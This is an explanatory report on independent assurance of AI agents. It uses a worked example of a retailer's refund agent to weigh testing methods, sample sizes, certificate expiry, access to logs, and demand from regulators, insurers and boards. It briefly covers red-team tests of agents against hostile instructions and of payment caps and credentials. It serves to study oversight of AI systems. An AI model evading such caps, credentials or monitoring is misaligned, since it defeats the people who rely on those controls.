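To test a claim that an agent decides refunds "correctly", an assessor needs a definition of "correctly". It could mean that an experienced employee with the same information would make the same decision under the refund policy. The assessor could then test the claim without establishing whether a customer's kettle is really cracked.

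Two tests could disprove this claim. In the first, the assessor uses the agent's own credential to send forbidden requests straight to the payment software, without involving the model. The assessor sets up test orders and requests a refund of £50.01, then a second refund on the same item, a refund to a different card, and one that would take the day's total past £20,000. If the software accepts any of them, the claim is false. The assessor has to use the live settings, since a cap that works on the test system may be missing from the real one.

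The second test measures the agent's judgement. The assessor picks 500 of the first week's decisions at random and has experienced staff decide the same cases without seeing what the agent did. If exactly 2.5% of the agent's decisions were wrong, the sample would contain 12 or 13 errors on average, and 20 or more only about 3% of the time. So 20 errors would be good grounds for rejecting the claim. At the earlier rate of £1 and three minutes per check, the 500 checks cost £500 and take 25 hours.

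Fifteen errors, or 3% of the sample, would be harder to interpret because that rate is above the limit but could easily be due to chance. It would not refute the claim, but an honest assessor would report the figure, and the retailer should check a larger sample before renewing the claim.

### What limits the evidence

An assessor examines the agent at one point in time, but the reader relies on the report later. Suppose the retailer obtains an annual certificate in January and replaces the model in February. Unless the certificate is cancelled under the scheme's rules, it still looks valid in December. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly test results, because an AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the annual audit.

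Shorter validity periods help but cost more. If an outside assessment costs £40,000, as in the earlier example, twelve full assessments a year would cost £480,000, while the retailer saves at most £192,000 a year by not having employees check small refunds. It would be better for the assessor to test the payment software, which rarely changes, once a year and after any change, and for the retailer to run the other tests itself each month.

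Access is a second difficulty. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that assessors said they couldn't get enough information about AI systems. Companies may want to protect trade secrets or put delivery first, or they may be unaware of the risks. Developers rarely let outsiders check their proprietary software, according to Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*. When the testing company QuantPi assessed a financial AI application from Unique in a pilot, the obstacles to testing the system's components included time limits, caps on resources and the protection of intellectual property, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Unique x QuantPi* (2025).

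Missing logs would limit the refund agent's assessor more than a lack of access to the model's internals, which neither test above requires. For refunds between £50 and £500, the retailer relies on an employee's approval, and the assessor can't tell careful approval from habitual clicking without records of how long reviewers took and what they rejected. Hsu and colleagues consider a company's own approval logs indispensable for this, even at Level 3. If a vendor won't release them, the assessor should leave human approval out of the conclusion and say so in the report.

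Assessors also lack agreed criteria. The British government says technical standards for AI are still developing, and cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could lead to harm. QuantPi had trouble choosing suitable measures and interpreting scores without a comparable baseline. An assessor of the refund agent would have the same problem. Whether a score of 97.5% is good depends on how often employees are right. If they get 3% of claims wrong, the agent does slightly better.

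Shared tests may eventually supply such baselines. MLCommons (2025), the non-profit behind the Agent Reliability Profile, has published a prototype "maturity ladder", on which an agent product climbs by meeting reliability thresholds for a particular task. Regulators haven't supplied baselines either. In April 2026, the US federal banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on managing model risk, so the guidance gives American banks no official criteria for either.

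Rare but severe failures are the hardest to rule out by testing, and researchers at Princeton University call them critical blockers for deployment. KPMG has a certificate for one of its own agents, aIQ Capture, which interviews the firm's professionals by voice to collect their expertise. CFO Dive reports that the agent went through more than 900 technical tests for AIUC-1, covering hallucinations, hostile instructions and other risks, and that KPMG said they revealed no critical or major vulnerabilities. Even that many tests could still miss a rare failure.

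If 900 tests of one kind, drawn at random from real use, produced no failures, they would rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 300. If KPMG's tests were spread evenly over five risks, each risk would get 180, enough to rule out a rate above about 1 in 60. The tests are still useful, because they would probably have revealed a serious weakness. Aisha Tahirkheli, the KPMG principal who oversees responsible AI in the firm's US operations, acknowledges that the certificate doesn't "eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

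For the worst failures, the assessor can examine the control meant to prevent them instead of counting runs without a failure. If the software that opens orders accepts only the order number attached to the case, a few dozen well-chosen attempts to open other orders and a reading of the code can give good reason to believe the agent can't open another customer's record.

This work takes people who understand machine learning, law and auditing, and few people understand all three. UK assurance firms say they struggle to recruit them. The government's roadmap adds that it is unclear which combination of skills an assessor needs, and that none of the existing personal certifications in AI assurance comes from a UKAS-accredited organisation. The firms UKAS is accrediting for ISO/IEC 42001 will be qualified to judge management systems, which takes different skills from testing a payment tool by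 attacking it. AI may also be making recruitment harder. Marc Welters, who chairs the Dutch association of IT auditors, told Alkan that AI is taking over the data-heavy tasks on which junior auditors used to learn.

### Whether certificates create false comfort

Critics of certification worry that a certificate could leave a company worse off than having none. A retailer will probably test a vendor's agent if it knows nobody has checked it, but may not bother if it sees a badge on the vendor's website, even one for a different product.

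The history of SOC 2 partly supports this objection. Zeltser writes that companies choose their own auditors, and that promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened the credibility of the whole scheme. In Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, Carl Mayes, the AICPA's vice president for ethics and firm quality, says that some firms rely too heavily on outside software platforms without applying the professional judgement that the standards require. The British government decided against certifying assurance methods for now, partly because a certificate could suggest that experts agree on the best method when they don't.

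Narrow claims with an expiry date are harder to misread. The insurer can see from the one-page claim that the retailer's assurance doesn't cover a £300 coffee machine, and a reader in February can see that the claim has expired. The claim also sets specific limits, so a sceptic can try to disprove it, which nobody can do with a general claim of "trustworthy AI".

This only helps people who read the page. A vendor can also make a claim so narrow that it is true but useless, such as having its agent certified only for refunds under £5. The insurer therefore has to say what it needs before the retailer and the assessor settle the scope. Tahirkheli's advice not to certify every agent also helps, because a company is more likely to read one certificate for its riskiest agent than 200 certificates.

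Software could enforce the expiry date for people who never read the document. Hsu and colleagues describe a bank whose agent carries a credential linked to its Profile, so that the payments platform can check what the agent is cleared to do. When the vendor releases a new model, the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent. The retailer's payment software could likewise refuse requests once the claim lapses. Employees would then have to handle about 533 small refunds a day whenever a renewal was missed. This would give the retailer a strong reason to retest on time, but perhaps also to decide that a change was too minor to require a retest.

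## How much demand there is for assurance

The retailer would learn something useful about its refund agent from an outside assessment, but it might still reasonably decide not to pay for one. Surveys that find weak safeguards show how many companies could use independent assurance, not how many will buy it. Most companies will pay only if someone requires the evidence, rewards them for having it or charges them more for lacking it.

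Consultants who estimated the size of the UK market for the government name four barriers that keep both demand and supply below their potential, in Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*. In the refund example, they might look like this:

| Barrier | What it could mean for the retailer |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | It can't tell a careful assessor from a careless one, so it hesitates to pay the careful one's higher fee |
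| Positive externalities | The assessor finds a fault in the vendor's platform, and 50 other shops benefit without paying |
| Uncertainty about the AI market | A new model or a change in the law could make the report out of date within months |
| Coordination failure | Insurers wait for comparable reports before they offer discounts, and companies wait for discounts before they buy reports |

Companies that buy assurance mostly want to protect their reputation, according to *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report from the UK's science and technology ministry (DSIT). Members of the public in the report's focus groups judged technology by familiar brands, word of mouth and certification marks. A company that cares mainly about reputation may therefore prefer a well-known certification mark to a careful assurance report that few people will read.

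### Rules that come late or leave agents out

A law can create paying customers for assurance by requiring it. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires an independent bias audit before an employer uses certain automated hiring tools. No comparable rule covers an agent that issues refunds to customers.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems could become a large source of demand, but they don't start until December 2027 or August 2028. Companies that expect to need an assessment have a reason to wait, because anything they buy now will be out of date by then. Even after the duties start, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems will be allowed to check their own compliance. Consultants will probably sell a lot of advice and paperwork as the deadlines approach, but the Act may produce far fewer independent assessments.

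American banks have also lost a possible reason to buy assurance. Model risk rules have traditionally led banks to have people other than the builders check their models, but the federal agencies' April 2026 guidance doesn't cover agents. Banks still have to manage the risks of their agents. Hsu and colleagues warn that a serious incident could force regulators to act before anyone has agreed on a common framework, and that the resulting rules would probably fit the risks badly. Demand from banks could then rise quickly.

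The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, predicted in July 2025 that compliance with regulation "will likely be removed as a motivator" for buying assurance, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*. The prediction fits the American guidance well but was too strong for the EU, where the duties are still law despite delays.

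Regulators can also require checks without requiring an outsider to do them. The UK's consumer regulator expects the retailer to check that its provider has prepared the agent properly, and the retailer's own staff can do that.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the US government (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They promised to set up internal controls, have outside auditors or evaluators check whether those controls work, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

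The accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap, because two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms. The criticism is still sound, because the accord, as described, would seemingly let a developer hire the firm that designed its controls to assess them. Desai also argues that assessments must stay affordable for smaller developers, which a firm interested only in high fees would be less likely to say.

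In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) had proposed a more demanding plan, in which private auditors would verify developers' safety claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". Both plans cover only the companies that build the most powerful models. Even if each of the six signatories spent £5 million a year on outside assessors, the total would be only £30 million a year. These assessments also wouldn't show whether a retailer's £50 cap holds.

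The accord could matter more if it changes what other buyers expect, or if it becomes compulsory. The White House is considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). So far this is a possible but fairly distant source of demand for assurance on companies' own agents.

### Business customers and insurers

Business customers can create demand for assurance even where no general law requires it. Many software vendors, for example, buy SOC 2 reports on their controls because large customers ask for them. techUK's *One year on* (2026) says procurement teams increasingly treat AI governance as a contractual requirement, and that investors want assurance evidence before they invest. It gives no figures for either claim, and techUK is a trade body whose members include assurance firms. The launch of the combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 offering in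 October is firmer evidence, though it mainly shows that the sellers expect demand.

Vendors have a better reason to buy assurance than the companies that use their agents. A vendor that pays £40,000 for a report and shows it to 50 customers spends £800 per customer. The retailer's report would cover only its own installation, so the retailer would bear the whole cost. The market may therefore produce plenty of reports on vendors' products and few on the caps and credentials that each customer sets up.

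Insurers can take evidence from assurance into account when they set prices. Armilla AI's *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* describes a hoped-for "virtuous circle" in which insurers charge less to companies that have had an independent assessment. Armilla sells AI insurance, so it would benefit if this happened. The paper also discusses a Californian bill that proposed a different reward: protecting developers from some lawsuits if an independent panel had approved their models. Critics doubt that this would share the risk fairly between developers and the public.

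An insurance discount alone will rarely pay for an assessment. If an insurer takes 10% off the premium, a company must be paying at least £400,000 a year for the saving to cover a £40,000 fee. An insurer that refuses cover gives a company a much stronger reason to get an assessment. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI claims from general liability policies. A company with such a clause can buy separate cover from an insurer that may ask for an assessment first. It can also carry the risk itself, in which case the exclusion creates no demand for assessments.

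By June 2025, some insurers were offering separate cover for losses from malfunctioning AI tools such as customer service chatbots, according to *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025). AIUC links its insurance to its own certificate. techUK says insurers now consider assurance when they decide what to cover, but there seem to be no public figures on how many do so or on the size of any discount.

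### Boards and financial auditors

Directors have reason to want an outside opinion, since they answer for systems that few of them can inspect. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports what Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, told a conference in September. Logan said that organisations were "becoming desperate for assurance" and that boards wanted to know whether the AI they were buying was safe. Logan gave no figures for how many organisations had bought assurance, and BCS leads the group that is trying to establish AI assurance as a profession.

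Audit firms see boards as potential customers. Five weeks after the White House accord, EY published *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), which urges boards to be more active in their oversight. But a board that wants to know more about a refund agent can ask its internal auditors before paying an outside firm.

The auditor of the retailer's accounts only needs to know that they correctly record the agent's small refunds, which total up to £4.8 million a year. Matching the refunds to bank payments provides much of the evidence for this. Even if the agent refunds a kettle that was never cracked, the payment still belongs in the accounts as a refund. The auditor is more likely to want a separate report when an outside provider runs the agent and keeps the records, because the retailer then can't show how the figures came about.

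### What the accounting firms have launched

In June 2025, Deloitte, EY and PwC told the Financial Times that they were preparing to sell assurance on AI. Kissin writes that they hoped to repeat their success in checking companies' environmental and social reporting. But part of that market depended on an EU rule that made such checks compulsory for large companies, and the EU has since exempted many of those companies.

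PwC's UK firm began offering AI assurance later that year. EY followed in April 2026 with services covering AI diagnostics, governance, risk management and controls (EY, 2026). Its press release was mostly about the agents it was giving its own auditors. EY said those agents will support 130,000 staff on 160,000 audits, but didn't say how many clients had bought the assurance services. Helping a client assess its readiness is closer to advice than to a signed conclusion, so the launch doesn't mean EY has overcome its earlier reluctance to vouch for an AI model.

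Deloitte expanded its own service, which also combines advice with assurance, in August, according to *Deloitte rolls out new AI controls and assurance offering for enterprise use* (Umesh, 2026). Frank Milano, who leads Deloitte's US assurance business, said "the gap between ambition and assurance is widening". He is describing a need that Deloitte hopes to sell services to meet.

Neither EY nor Deloitte appears to have published client numbers or revenue for these services. The launches show that large firms expect demand and are willing to spend some money to meet it. But the launches are weak evidence that many companies are buying, because an accounting firm can add a service quite cheaply using staff it already has.

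### What the UK market figures count

The UK government has tried to measure the whole market. DSIT estimates that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK in 2024, employed 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion of gross value added. Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they use up in producing it, so it is not the same as what customers spent. The firms fall into four groups:

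| Kind of firm | Number |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms, for which assurance is one business among several | 182 |
| Specialised assurance firms | 84 |
| In-house adopters, which assure AI that they use themselves | 33 |

DSIT counts advice, training and software tools as well as assessments. A consultancy that helps the retailer write an AI policy could count, and so could a developer that sells testing software, though neither signs an independent conclusion about an agent. The specialised firms generated about £360 million of the total, and they sell advice and tools too. The UK government says third-party providers make up a relatively small part of the market. Its 2025 roadmap mentions 161 UK-based assurance firms, which suggests many of the 524 have their headquarters abroad.

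The two official projections for 2035 differ by more than £12 billion:

| Value added in 2035 | What it assumes | Average growth needed from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| £6.53 billion | The market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many barriers remain | About 18.5% a year |
| £18.8 billion | Barriers to widespread AI adoption fall | About 30% a year |

The lower figure extends a trend from a very small base. An official study in 2023 found only 17 specialised firms, compared with 84 the following year, although some of that increase may come from a more thorough search. The roadmap gives the higher figure without explaining the calculation, which seems to assume that companies will buy more assurance as they use more AI. That is plausible, but they could also use more AI and check it themselves. DSIT puts the UK's mature cyber security assurance industry at nearly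 £4 billion, so AI assurance would have to grow to almost five times that size to reach the higher figure.

DSIT also estimates that possible demand exceeds suppliers' current turnover by between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion. The width of that range shows how little anyone knows about what buyers would pay. Neither projection separates agents from other AI, or independent assessment from advice. (Readers may also come across a forecast of over £18 billion a year by 2030, in Social Market Foundation's *AI assurance market could generate over £18bn a year*. That is an older think-tank estimate and has nothing to do with the government's £18.8 billion.)

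### The roadmap's first year

In its September 2025 roadmap, the government promised to make it easier to buy assurance with confidence. It planned a consortium that would spend its first year writing a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for assessors. In the same year, the consortium would map what information assessors need from the companies they examine. The government also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

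The consortium did not begin work until nine months later. techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* dates its launch to 9 June 2026. BCS chairs the consortium, and the other members include the national accreditation body, the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* adds two tasks for the first year, which are to make recommendations on data standards and on how the profession should grow.

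According to techUK, the code, the skills framework and the information map were all still in progress in late September 2026. The National Physical Laboratory had launched a Centre for AI Measurement to help make test results comparable. The fund was apparently only just opening, although applications were due to open in spring 2026 under the roadmap. A company choosing an assessor that autumn had little more official help than a year earlier, but it would be unfair to call this a failure when the consortium was less than four months old.

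These measures address supply more than demand. A register of qualified assessors would help the retailer avoid bad assessors and might make an insurer more willing to trust the report, but it wouldn't give the retailer a reason to commission one.

### Whether the retailer should pay £40,000

The retailer can compare the fee with what the assessment would be worth in a year. Suppose that a leak of customers' addresses has a 5% chance of happening and would cost it £150,000 that insurance doesn't cover, and that an assessor would halve the chance. Suppose also that its insurance costs £30,000, and that a hotel chain is thinking of ordering kettles and toasters worth £60,000 a year in profit. These figures are invented, but a real company would need to estimate the same things:

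| Benefit | Calculation | Value in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided loss | 2.5% of £150,000 | £3,750 |
| Cheaper insurance | 10% of £30,000 | £3,000 |
| Contract won | The report raises the chance of winning the order from 30% to 50%: 20% of £60,000 | £12,000 |
| Total | | £18,750 |

On these figures, the assessment isn't worth buying. If the hotel chain refused to deal with the retailer without a report, and a report gave the retailer an even chance of winning the order, the contract row would rise to £30,000. The total would then be £36,750, still just short of the fee. A second customer that also required a report would make the assessment clearly worth buying. The avoided loss hardly affects the result, because the retailer's own limits already make serious losses unlikely.

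A company with weaker controls would gain more from an assessment, but it may be among the least willing to buy one. If the chance of a leak were 40% and an assessor could halve it, the avoided loss alone would be £30,000. But a company that doesn't know what its agents can access is unlikely to know that its risk is 40%, and may not want an outsider to write it down.

The retailer could also buy a smaller assessment. For £6,000, an assessor might spend four days, at £1,500 a day, testing only the software that enforces the payment limits and controls which orders the agent can open. If this brought the same reduction in risk and the same insurance discount, it would be worth £6,750. Without the discount, it would cost more than it saves, so the retailer should first ask the insurer whether it would accept the smaller report.

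### Cheaper ways to get the evidence

Internal auditors can do much of the same work. They don't report to the refund team, they already have access to the ledger, and one of them could spend an afternoon trying to refund £50.01 with the agent's credential. BCS expects some organisations to give the job to an internal audit or risk team, some to hire outsiders and some to do both. An internal report may well be enough for the retailer's directors. An insurer has more reason to doubt it, because the retailer pays the auditors and decides which of their findings to pass on.

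A vendor's statement about its own product costs the retailer almost nothing. It is worth more if the vendor promises in the contract to pay if the statement is false, because the vendor then has a reason to check it. But the retailer can collect only if the vendor has the money to pay.

Automated tests are probably the strongest competitor to an annual report. The retailer already runs 200 fixed requests every night, so its evidence is never more than a day old, while an annual report can be eleven months out of date. Hsu and colleagues expect large platforms to be able to produce basic, untested Profiles of their agents largely automatically, because they already record how each agent is set up.

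The weakness of automated tests is that the retailer chooses the requests and sees the results first. An insurer could reduce this problem by supplying some hidden requests and receiving the results directly, perhaps for a few hundred pounds a month. It might still pay someone to check once a year that the retailer is testing the live agent and not a better-behaved copy.

DSIT's market figures include sales of testing tools as well as outside assessments. The UK market could therefore reach £6.53 billion mainly through sales of tools and advice, even if few companies pay an outsider to sign a conclusion about a particular agent.
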